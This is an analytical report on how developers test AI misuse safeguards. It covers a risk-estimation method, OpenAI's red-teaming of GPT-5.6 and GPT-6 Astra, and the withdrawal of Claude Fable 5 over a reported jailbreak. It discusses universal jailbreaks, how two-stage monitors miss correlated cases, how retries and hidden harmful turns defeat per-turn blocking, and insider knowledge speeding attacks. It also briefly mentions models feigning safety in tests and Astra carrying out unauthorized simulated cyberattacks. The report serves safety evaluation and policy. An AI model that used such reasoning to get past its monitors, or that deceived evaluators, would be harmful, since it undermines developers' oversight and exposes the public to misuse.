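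The assumption of a single route suits some harms better than others. Cyber misuse has many routes, and no list of requests will cover them all. The paper suggests testing the tasks that are easiest to get help with, or that look most like legitimate work, and arguing that someone who can't jailbreak the model for those tasks can't do so for the rest. That seems reasonable, but it requires evidence that the chosen tasks are the easiest.

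Red-teamers must be at least as skilled as attackers on average, and as well motivated, but they need not resemble them in other ways. That standard is plausibly met when one expert is compared with one novice, but it is less reassuring when a red team of perhaps twenty stands in for the millions of people who use a popular product. In Anthropic's public challenge, four of the 339 people who passed the first question passed all eight. A random panel of twenty of them would have included none of those four nearly four times out of five, and the developer would have concluded that a complete jailbreak was out of reach. Hiring for skill or running an open bounty improves the odds of including such people. But the average effort an individual needs is the wrong measure once people share what they find, because everyone else then only has to look up the first finder's work.

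Measuring attack effort in hours is convenient because attackers' patience can also be measured in hours, but attackers can pay for other people's time. At $520 an hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's top bounty, $30,000 would buy about 58 hours of a skilled red-teamer's work. The people who completed the public challenge took 50 hours on average. So someone who fits the paper's definition of a novice might be able to buy a jailbreak and spend almost no time on it. The fictional developer therefore gives its red team a cash budget and monitors the black market, though monitoring helps only if the sale happens where the developer can see it. Automated attacks create the same difficulty because they use computing power more than human time.

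The weakest premise is the estimate of how long attackers will keep trying. The developer surveys experts for this estimate, as well as for the number of attempts and the damage per success, but the experts have few real cases to learn from. In the invented example, if 900 people gave up within 100 hours instead of 950, twice as many would get through, and a survey is very unlikely to distinguish 90% from 95%. The paper calls the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advises caution wherever the conclusion is sensitive to the model's details, but it still considers an uncertain model generally more helpful than none.

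A developer can respond to uncertainty by choosing pessimistic figures throughout. According to the paper, however, an evaluation that is too pessimistic will "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. The uplift model also has no term for over-refusal, so the developer has to measure that separately.

Daily patching doesn't fix a private jailbreak that the output classifier misses, and even a known one may take longer than a day to fix. Anthropic expected ordinary fixes to take one to ten days, and fixes for fundamental weaknesses to take weeks or months. In the table above, that is the difference between 73 people and 260. The simulation is less strict because it allows a month, but it assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers, which seems doubtful for one that makes the news.

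The last premise, that the safeguards stay on, gets the least support. The only evidence for it is the developer's own policies and the apparent lack of any outsider both willing and able to remove the safeguards. This evidence doesn't cover the developer's own mistakes, such as when Anthropic's classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for almost a year. A developer could reduce this risk by making the argument separately for each way of reaching the model. The GovAI report recommends this because the same model often has different safeguards on different platforms.

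The method also assumes that the model will behave in use as it does in tests. According to the paper, a model is unlikely to pretend to be safe during testing, partly because models did not appear able to do so reliably. That judgment was about the models of early 2025, and a developer would have to make it again for each new one.

### Use so far

No developer appears to have published a risk estimate made with this method. The closest real document is Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, from the same month, which follows a similar sequence of steps but has no numerical target. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two government bodies with testing the company's assumptions about evidence, monitoring and rapid response, and with pointing out where its threat models might need more support. This is close to the outside criticism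 in AISI's fifth step, though it doesn't involve an uplift model.

One obstacle is a lack of data. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes this partly to the pace of development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on how well they work. Measuring the success curves is also a problem because it requires uplift trials, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers, funders and regulators to make standard practice.

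A developer could use part of the method without knowing how many attackers there are. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply the risk equally in all three situations, so they cancel out when the developer calculates the share of the unguarded model's uplift that the safeguards remove. A claim such as "the safeguards remove 80% of the uplift" would still depend on estimates of attackers' patience and their success over time. It would not show that the remaining 20% is acceptable, but two companies could compare their figures if they agreed on the attackers and the list of requests.

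## OpenAI's GPT-5.6: testers who could see inside the guard system

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, it let AISI's testers read the policy that its monitor enforces and follow the monitor's reasoning as it evaluated their messages. The testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round. OpenAI worked on fixes for the jailbreaks they reported and released the model. Whether the release was reasonable depends largely on how much the inside information had helped the testers.

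OpenAI had been letting outsiders test its safeguards for about a year. They attacked the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent, a product released in July 2025 that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI had sent the company more than a dozen vulnerability reports by that September, some of which led to engineering fixes or changes in policies and classifiers. OpenAI shared non-public tools and design details with AISI, and used the universal jailbreaks AISI found to measure improvements in its monitoring.

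In spring 2026 AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration fault, so AISI could not check whether the final setup worked. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT and to developers.

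OpenAI did have some evidence about the final setup, which blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from separate campaigns by other outside red-teamers. In biology, OpenAI found that sustained expert attacks could make the model fail, but the classifier behind it detected the important ones. Both results cover attacks OpenAI already knew about. In the check that AISI did not carry out, a team that had just broken the system could have tried something new.

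### The safeguards in July 2026

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI rates all three as "High" in both biological and cyber capability, one level below "Critical", the top of its scale. They share most of their safeguards, starting with the model's refusal training.

A two-stage monitor backs up the model. First, a fast topic classifier checks only whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the response using OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Sol and Terra also have the activation classifiers that can pause an answer while the model is writing it. These classifiers feed into the same reasoning model.

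This design saves money, because the expensive model reads only a small part of the traffic. However, the reasoning model never sees a conversation that the topic classifiers miss. If the first stage caught 95% of harmful conversations and the second caught 85% of those, the monitor as a whole would catch about 81%. (These figures are invented.)

Accounts that keep triggering the monitor may get closer monitoring, stricter blocking or a ban. Vetted security researchers and life-science organisations can apply for trusted access, which relaxes some of the blocks but keeps the monitoring. OpenAI still withholds the most dangerous kinds of help from them.

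Most of the improvement over GPT-5.5 seems to have come from the monitor. When OpenAI attacked the models alone, with all other safeguards switched off, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI says that with the full system on, Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It doesn't say how much of the extra activity was harmful, and it acknowledges that the safeguards hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

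OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of how much the safeguards hinder defenders. Security teams often write a proof-of-concept exploit to check whether a flaw is real and how urgently they need to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of such tasks with the ordinary safeguards and 90% with Daybreak Blue, the trusted-access version. OpenAI deliberately blocks most of this work because an attacker can use the same exploit. The protection therefore depends heavily on the vetting, and a criminal with a stolen trusted account would not need a jailbreak for these tasks.

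### What the recall figures mean

Recall is the share of high-risk cases that a monitor flags. OpenAI measured it on a deliberately difficult set that included borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations team, and synthetic examples of misuse it had not yet observed. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples.

| Domain | Recall on prompts | Recall on responses | Overall recall |
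|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The monitor's 80.6% recall on cyber requests depends on the test set, and a set with more blatant requests would have given a higher figure. Attackers may succeed less often than the 19.4% miss rate, because the model may refuse a request that the monitor misses and a user who keeps trying may lose their account. But an attacker who adapts to the monitor could succeed far more than 19.4% of the time.

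The table also roughly shows how much the monitor's errors overlap. Suppose a case counts as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the response. If the two checks missed cases independently, overall recall would be 98.7% in biology and 94.9% in cyber. The measured figures are lower, and in cyber the check on prompts adds less than one percentage point to the check on responses. So a cyber request that gets past one check will usually get past the other. This may be because a well-disguised cyber task doesn't look harmful at any stage.

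OpenAI does not publish a false-alarm rate next to these figures, so they can't show how many legitimate users the monitor blocks.

A high recall also depends on whose definition of high risk is used. SecureBio, the non-profit that helped xAI write its test questions, ran its own biology test on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 99% of the benign ones. SecureBio noted that the answers Sol did give varied a lot in risk, so not all of the answers to the remaining third were dangerous. Still, a reader who saw only the 94.8% recall would probably expect SecureBio to find fewer gaps.

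OpenAI also tested its monitor on prompts that red-teamers wrote while working through six new tasks. The tasks stand in for parts of a more advanced threat, in which an expert creates a novel biological weapon. The monitor caught 93.5% of the key prompts. OpenAI describes this as an early result, but it is useful because the red-teamers were pursuing a goal over several steps, which is closer to the threat that concerns the company than a list of separate questions.

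### Automated search, and how much capability a jailbreak preserves

OpenAI looked for universal jailbreaks through automated search, attacks by private red-teaming firms and attacks by AISI. The automated search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. At an illustrative price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about a million dollars.

The company tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, where the model has to complete whole tasks over as many as hundreds of steps:

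| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, first version of the safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after fixes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly damages the model's abilities. The difference between the second and third rows shows how much the safeguards stop. An answer rate can't separate the jailbreak's effect on the model's abilities from the effect of the safeguards.

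The measure is particularly useful for cyber misuse because a program can usually check whether an attack works, whereas testers in chemistry or biology have to rely on rubrics or experts. In earlier tests, two known jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's score on science questions by a third or more. But OpenAI's search found a jailbreak that left GPT-5.6 Sol with more than 99% of its original score, so developers can't assume that jailbreaking a model will make it worse at hacking.

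The 0% applies only to that one attack, and OpenAI does not report how the second- or tenth-best attack did against the final system. The company expects every model to have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort".

### Four private teams and AISI

Four private red-teaming organisations got access on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the public launch. OpenAI gave them a test version of the product that showed in real time how the classifiers had labelled each message, along with the monitor's reasoning. The testers combined human experts with automated methods. All four organisations had worked with OpenAI before and already knew how it classifies threats, which saved time. They may therefore also have shared some of its assumptions about where an attack would come from.

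The teams looked for universal jailbreaks in biology and cyber. The longer tests for promising attacks included CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop exploits. OpenAI says it dealt with all the findings before launch. It does not say how many there were or how long they took to find, so the result can't be compared with those of other programs, such as Anthropic's bounties. OpenAI continued testing while a preview version was available.

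AISI's testing is more informative, although OpenAI gives it only a paragraph. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system, and AISI attacked it again. AISI had the same information as the private teams, plus the exact wording of the policy. Some of its universal jailbreaks let the model complete long tasks that involved finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. AISI often developed them within hours, and they appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive hacking.

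By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected more red-teaming to find similar ones. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that expectation. Still, "within hours" is hard to reconcile with "considerable time and effort" unless the testers' inside information explains most of the speed.

These results are consistent with FAR.AI's count of zero for the same model that month, because FAR.AI ran a fixed list of attacks while AISI's testers could adapt. They also show how little a million dollars' worth of automated search can rule out, since even after the fixes that followed it, a few experts could find weaknesses in an afternoon or two, at least with help.

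### Do long tasks protect the system?

OpenAI also argues that its cyber safeguards are good enough because the three disasters it worries about most would each take a model many turns of work, and the attacker's effort grows exponentially if every turn needs its own jailbreak. These disasters are an attack on industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a theft of billions of dollars from international banks.

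The arithmetic supports this if the turns are independent and a single block ends the task. The chance of finishing a task of *n* turns is then *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that one turn gets through:

| Chance per turn | 10 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

A monitor that misses 95% of harmful turns sounds useless, but it would stop more than 99% of tasks that take 100 turns. OpenAI's own search may have produced an example. Against the first version of the safeguards, its best jailbreak completed about an eighth as many tasks as it did with blocking off. If the tasks took 200 turns each, a monitor that let through 98.9% of turns would be enough to produce that result. (The data would also fit a monitor that blocked most tasks at the first turn and missed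 the rest completely.)

In the last row of the table, an attacker with one reusable jailbreak that works on 99.9% of turns finishes nine out of ten 100-turn tasks. The independence assumption also fails in that case, because a jailbreak that gets past the monitor on turn 3 will probably get past it on turn 4. In the extreme case, the jailbreak works on every turn of some tasks and no turn of others, so task length makes no difference.

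OpenAI knows this, which is why it concentrates on universal jailbreaks and is less concerned about those that work for a single task. The argument then depends on universal jailbreaks being hard to find, but AISI found at least one in every round. The length of cyberattacks is therefore a good reason to test for universal jailbreaks, but it offers little reassurance once somebody has one.

Even without a reusable jailbreak, the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the length of the task only if a block ends the task. If the attacker can retry blocked turns and each attempt has a 95% chance of getting through, a 100-turn task takes about 105 attempts on average. Suppose instead that the developer closes the account at the third block and the attacker has to start over. The chance of finishing before the account is closed is about 11%, compared with 0.6% if the first block is final and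 near certainty if blocks have no consequences. OpenAI's argument therefore relies on the speed of its bans as much as on its classifiers, and it has not published any test of how quickly it bans people.

Many turns in a cyberattack also look harmless. If only five turns out of 100 contain anything a monitor could object to, and each of those has a 95% chance of getting through, 77% of tasks will finish without being blocked. OpenAI acknowledged this kind of problem two months later, when it wrote that users can combine steps that are each permissible, across sessions, accounts and products, into something harmful. A monitor that judges one conversation at a time will tend to miss such combinations.

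### Does inside information make the results too pessimistic?

AISI's testers knew which safeguard was responsible for a refusal, which ordinary attackers don't, and this can greatly shorten the search for a working attack. Suppose a system has three checks, and an attacker has 20 ideas for getting past each one, of which one works. An attacker who can see which check failed can solve them one at a time, in at most 60 attempts. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded may have to try all 8,000 combinations. Real systems are messier, since an idea that gets past one check may trip another, and outsiders learn something from refusals too. But the testers' advantage is still plausibly large, and OpenAI is right that real attackers would not have this information.

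It is less clear that the advantage is large enough. If a jailbreak takes AISI five hours and would take an equally skilled outsider ten times as long, the outsider would need 50 hours, about what the successful participants in Anthropic's public challenge needed. If it would take the outsider a hundred times as long, that is 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. A criminal group or a state could spend that long on it, and perhaps so could an expert with spare time. The inside information also helps only with finding a jailbreak, so people who copy a published one don't need it.

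A safeguard policy may not stay secret, either. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key, because designs leak and keys are easier to replace. A policy that many employees, contractors and testers have read is more like a design than a key. If the safeguards are strong only while outsiders don't know how they work, the developer should at least say so and plan for a leak.

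Faster repair is a better argument for grey-box testing than realism. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning can report why it classified a message as harmless, and the developer can then correct that mistake instead of training against one wording. OpenAI makes roughly this case, saying the access let testers probe likely weak points far more systematically.

AISI's results give mixed support for this. After OpenAI fixed what AISI reported, AISI found something else, which suggests that the early fixes did not address the underlying weakness. But AISI could also have kept succeeding while the system became much harder to break. The time AISI needed in each round would settle the question, because it should rise if the fixes generalise, but OpenAI has published only that it was often a matter of hours. Comparing this with the six hours for GPT-5.5 doesn't help, since OpenAI says it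 gave testers more access to the safeguards in the GPT-5.6 round than ever before. If the safeguards and the testers' information both improved, a similar time could mean that the safeguards are considerably stronger.

OpenAI could measure the advantage directly by having a second team of similar skill attack the same system through the ordinary product. The company could then use the ratio between the two teams' times to decide how far to discount grey-box results. The estimate would be noisy with only a few jailbreaks per team, but the discount is currently a guess, and OpenAI relied on it in deciding to release GPT-5.6. Its Safety Advisory Group used an internal safeguards report for that decision, which contains details that the company considers too useful to attackers to publish. Those details may include such a comparison.

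### GPT-6 Astra and its smaller relatives

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cyber, so a jailbreak would give an attacker much more than one for GPT-5.6. This time OpenAI put more work into the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives the results for biology as well, and for two smaller models that followed on 22 September. All of them are for the model alone, without the monitor:

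| Share of attacks refused | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The gap is partly due to how OpenAI made the test. It had other models write attacks designed to break earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. Half of the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which guards against the possibility that Astra had only learned patterns in the attacks it was trained on. But none of the attacks were designed to beat Astra, and attacks that were would give lower figures.

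A second test used attackers that could react to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI counts the model as successful over *n* attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*, a much more relevant measure than an average over attacks. Astra again did better than its predecessors, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

SecureBio's test suggests that the complete system improved too. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of benign biology requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%, which means it refused nearly five times as many of them.

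The company also reran the old cyber jailbreaks and systematic variations on them. None led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench. This is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's fixes extend beyond the exact attacks that prompted them, though it can't separate the effect of the fixes from that of Astra's better refusals. Automated searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits, and OpenAI took steps against those. One part of this work used 200,000 GPU hours. That figure excludes the computing power of the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers are more efficient, so it doesn't mean that Astra got less testing than GPT-5.6.

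Four private organisations also tested Astra, and this time OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria. These were stricter than for GPT-5.6, where an attack counted as a candidate if it produced forbidden output on several examples. For Astra, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that the policies forbid and also leave the model able to do the work, which the testers checked on ExploitBench for cyber. The testers may also have had less information, since OpenAI mentions telling them which stage had blocked a message but doesn't mention sharing the monitor's reasoning. Astra is probably harder to break than GPT-5.6, but a stricter definition and less access would each have lowered the count even if it weren't.

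The more important difference is that OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguard tests does not include a round by AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards every time. AISI did publish a study of Astra in late September, but it examined unauthorized cyberattacks that the model carried out in simulations, not whether a user can get past the safeguards.

Astra also has a protection that these counts don't reflect. When an account looks risky, OpenAI switches the model to a stricter refusal policy and has the monitor consider more of the user's history. This addresses the weakness in the argument about long tasks, because an attacker who keeps retrying or spreads the work over several conversations should find each further step harder. How well it works depends on how soon OpenAI recognises a risky account and whether the attacker can open a new one.

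The GPT-5.6 results still matter for products on sale after Astra's release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) states that the versions of Sol and Luna added to ChatGPT in August have the same safeguards as the July models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have them too. Both GPT-6 models are much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at refusing the attacks in the table, although OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones. The monitor behind them has the same design as the one that AISI got past in every round. AISI expected to find similar jailbreaks, and that expectation applies to this design until someone tests it again.

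## Claude Fable 5: a reported jailbreak that took a model offline

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, over a single bypass that the company considered minor. The model returned nearly three weeks later with a stricter classifier, and the government never publicly explained exactly what it thought the bypass could do. A month after the withdrawal, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 knowing that AISI expected to find more universal jailbreaks.

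On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a program that lets vetted defenders look for flaws in important software before attackers find them. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers that detect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content. The system hands risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

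The cyber safeguards follow the two-stage design of Constitutional Classifiers++. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless, and called this a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench tasks when nobody was trying to evade them, but on average only after 27 turns.

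### Testing before the launch

Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks for its red teams, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building ransomware. It kept the tasks easy enough that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do them, so that a failure would point to the safeguards and not to the model's lack of skill. Several outside teams attacked Opus 4.8, protected by nearly the same safeguards, instead of Fable 5.

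| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Fable 5 | a few hours, then about two days | answers to single cyber questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | none |
| Trajectory Labs | mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about ten days | a Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
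| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 20 hours | none |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | not stated | no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | no harmful single request answered |

Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could rewind the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. The tasks were mostly simple, and SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Anthropic as saying it had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones.

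This is good evidence that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than its predecessors, but weaker evidence about how long a determined attacker would need. People in the bounties could not automate their attacks or rewind after a block, and a criminal can do both. The private bounty, which did target Fable 5, was short and admitted only people who passed verification.

The total effort is also unclear. According to ITPro, Anthropic claimed in its launch announcement that a bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* put all the red-teaming, including work by the US government, at "thousands of hours". The efforts in the table with a stated length total a little over 1,100 hours, counting a day as eight hours of one person's time. The rest must have come from the private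 bounty, internal teams and the government, for which Anthropic gave no figures.

The claim of "no universal jailbreak" again depends on how "universal" is defined. In Anthropic's earlier chemical and biological bounties, a jailbreak counted as universal if it got answers to every question on a list. For cyber misuse, the company required it to unblock most or all tasks, including long ones in which the model works as an agent. Within hours, AISI had a method that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It had not reliably unblocked the long tasks by the launch, but it was still changing its attack and thought it might succeed. AISI also warned that the time it had spent did not measure how robust the safeguards were, because it had needed to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

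Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That is a modest claim for a product with hundreds of millions of potential users, and it helps explain the company's later position. From the start, Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or difficult to develop and to catch successful ones through monitoring, rather than to build a system that nobody could break. To support this monitoring, it began keeping the data of Fable 5's business customers for 30 days.

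### From a phone call to a shutdown

Two jailbreak claims with no known connection circulated that week. The first came from Pliny the Liberator, the online name of a well-known jailbreaker of AI models. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what he said was Fable 5's system prompt. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general public information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company argued that persuading the model to continue after a refusal does not switch off the classifiers, which run separately. That is true of the design, but outsiders had to rely on the company's account of what the answers contained.

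The second claim led to the shutdown. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get information out of Fable 5 that its safeguards should have blocked, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, attribute this account to two people familiar with Amazon. They add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's leading models.

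It is unclear why Amazon was testing the model. A source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

On Friday 12 June, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source close to Anthropic said the company got a 90-minute deadline and no earlier warning of a national security concern, but White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and that the government had then acted reluctantly.

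Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by 10 pm. According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

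Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday to meet officials, but the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that in the same period the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

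### What the bypass was said to yield

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the Amazon report. The bypass led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models on the same problems and found that Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.7 (an open-weight Chinese model) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic lists could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

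Anthropic's description had changed a little since the night of the shutdown, 12 June, when it wrote that the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities and did not mention exploit code. By then it had seen a demonstration and a report that it believed to be the basis for the order, and it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The later account may reflect a closer reading, but the exploit matters because writing one is a step closer to an attack than finding a flaw.

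Anthropic nevertheless put the whole finding in its least serious category, a minor jailbreak. It sorts jailbreaks by how far they get past the safety margin. A minor one gets answers to requests that are probably harmless or at worst ambiguous, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one is the most serious. According to SecurityBrief UK, the scheme Anthropic published in early July classes exploit development as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. The single exploit could therefore arguably belong in the middle category. Anthropic responds that this was routine defensive work, as proof-of-concept exploits often are.

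### What the government was worried about

Officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities but did not specify which ones. One told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. This is a reply to Anthropic's complaint that the same standard would halt every company's releases. If the government cares about a jailbreak only when the model is unusually dangerous, most models would be unaffected. The official added that any future model above that level would have to go through the government before release.

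Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* (2026) also argues that if Fable 5 is easy to jailbreak, it should face the same restrictions as Mythos 5. This seems right, but only if the jailbreak removes most of the protection. The safeguards are all that separates Fable 5, a product for everybody, from Mythos 5, which Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell openly. A jailbreak that unlocks a single low-risk behaviour leaves most of that difference in place.

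The order was also an odd way to address a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. It covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already have the relevant safeguards lifted and so didn't need a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, the order would still have left American criminals free to use the jailbreak.

Other reported concerns fit the order better. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Anthropic's restricted model, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China, though a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications firm's access soon after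 officials asked. The administration and Anthropic had also been fighting since early in the year over military use of Anthropic's models, but Sacks denied that this played a part.

Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the same jailbreak. If it had, acting quickly would have mattered more than carefully measuring the jailbreak's severity. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations with the company.

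The letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published the report, any test the government ran before acting, or the standard Fable 5 had to meet to return. Almost all public information about the bypass therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the bypass being minor.

### Evidence that would have settled it

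Anthropic's retest shows that weaker models could also produce Amazon's examples, but not how much more the same technique could have produced. Amazon's researchers may have picked easy targets, and a method that finds simple flaws in one program might also find harder-to-find ones in another.

Anthropic's own capability evaluations suggest how much was at stake. These are scores for the underlying model with its safeguards off, next to those for Opus 4.8, which Fable 5's users could reach anyway:

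| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known vulnerability from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Crash a fully patched program without clues | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Turn such a flaw into at least a basic means of attack | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Build a working exploit for a stripped-down part of Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% |

A jailbreak that only helped people find flaws would add modestly to what Opus 4.8 can do. One that unlocked exploit development would multiply the success rate by ten on the last task. Amazon's report contained mostly help with finding flaws, plus one example of exploit development that was easy enough for Haiku to do. The most important question was whether the technique also worked on hard exploits, and Anthropic does not describe a test of this. It does say that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models.

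A small experiment could have answered it. The tester would run the technique on 20 of the Firefox trials and count working exploits. If it gave full access to the model's abilities, about 18 should succeed. If it added nothing to Opus 4.8, about two should. The gap is so wide that even a jailbreak that damaged the model's performance by half would stand out. Three users with the same 20 trials, one on unguarded Mythos 5, one on Fable 5 with the technique and one on Opus 4.8, would measure the model's contribution with and without the bypass. (Uplift for people would need a larger trial, but this would show whether there was anything to give them.)

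To check how broadly the technique works, the tester would try it on unfamiliar programs and then on different stages of an attack, such as moving through a network or writing malware. If the technique had to be redesigned each time, Anthropic was right to call it narrow.

Someone other than the finder should also reproduce the result from the written description and record how many attempts each success takes. The tester has to check which model produced each answer, because a blocked request to Fable 5 usually goes to Opus 4.8, which could find these vulnerabilities by itself. A harmful-looking answer from the fallback model is not a break of Fable 5's safeguards.

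None of this requires new science, and the government had people who could do it, since CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards before the relaunch. But they could hardly have done it in 90 minutes. Officials who feared an attack was already under way might reasonably have suspended the model first and tested afterwards, but the suspension would then need a deadline and a stated result that would end it. Anthropic has said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

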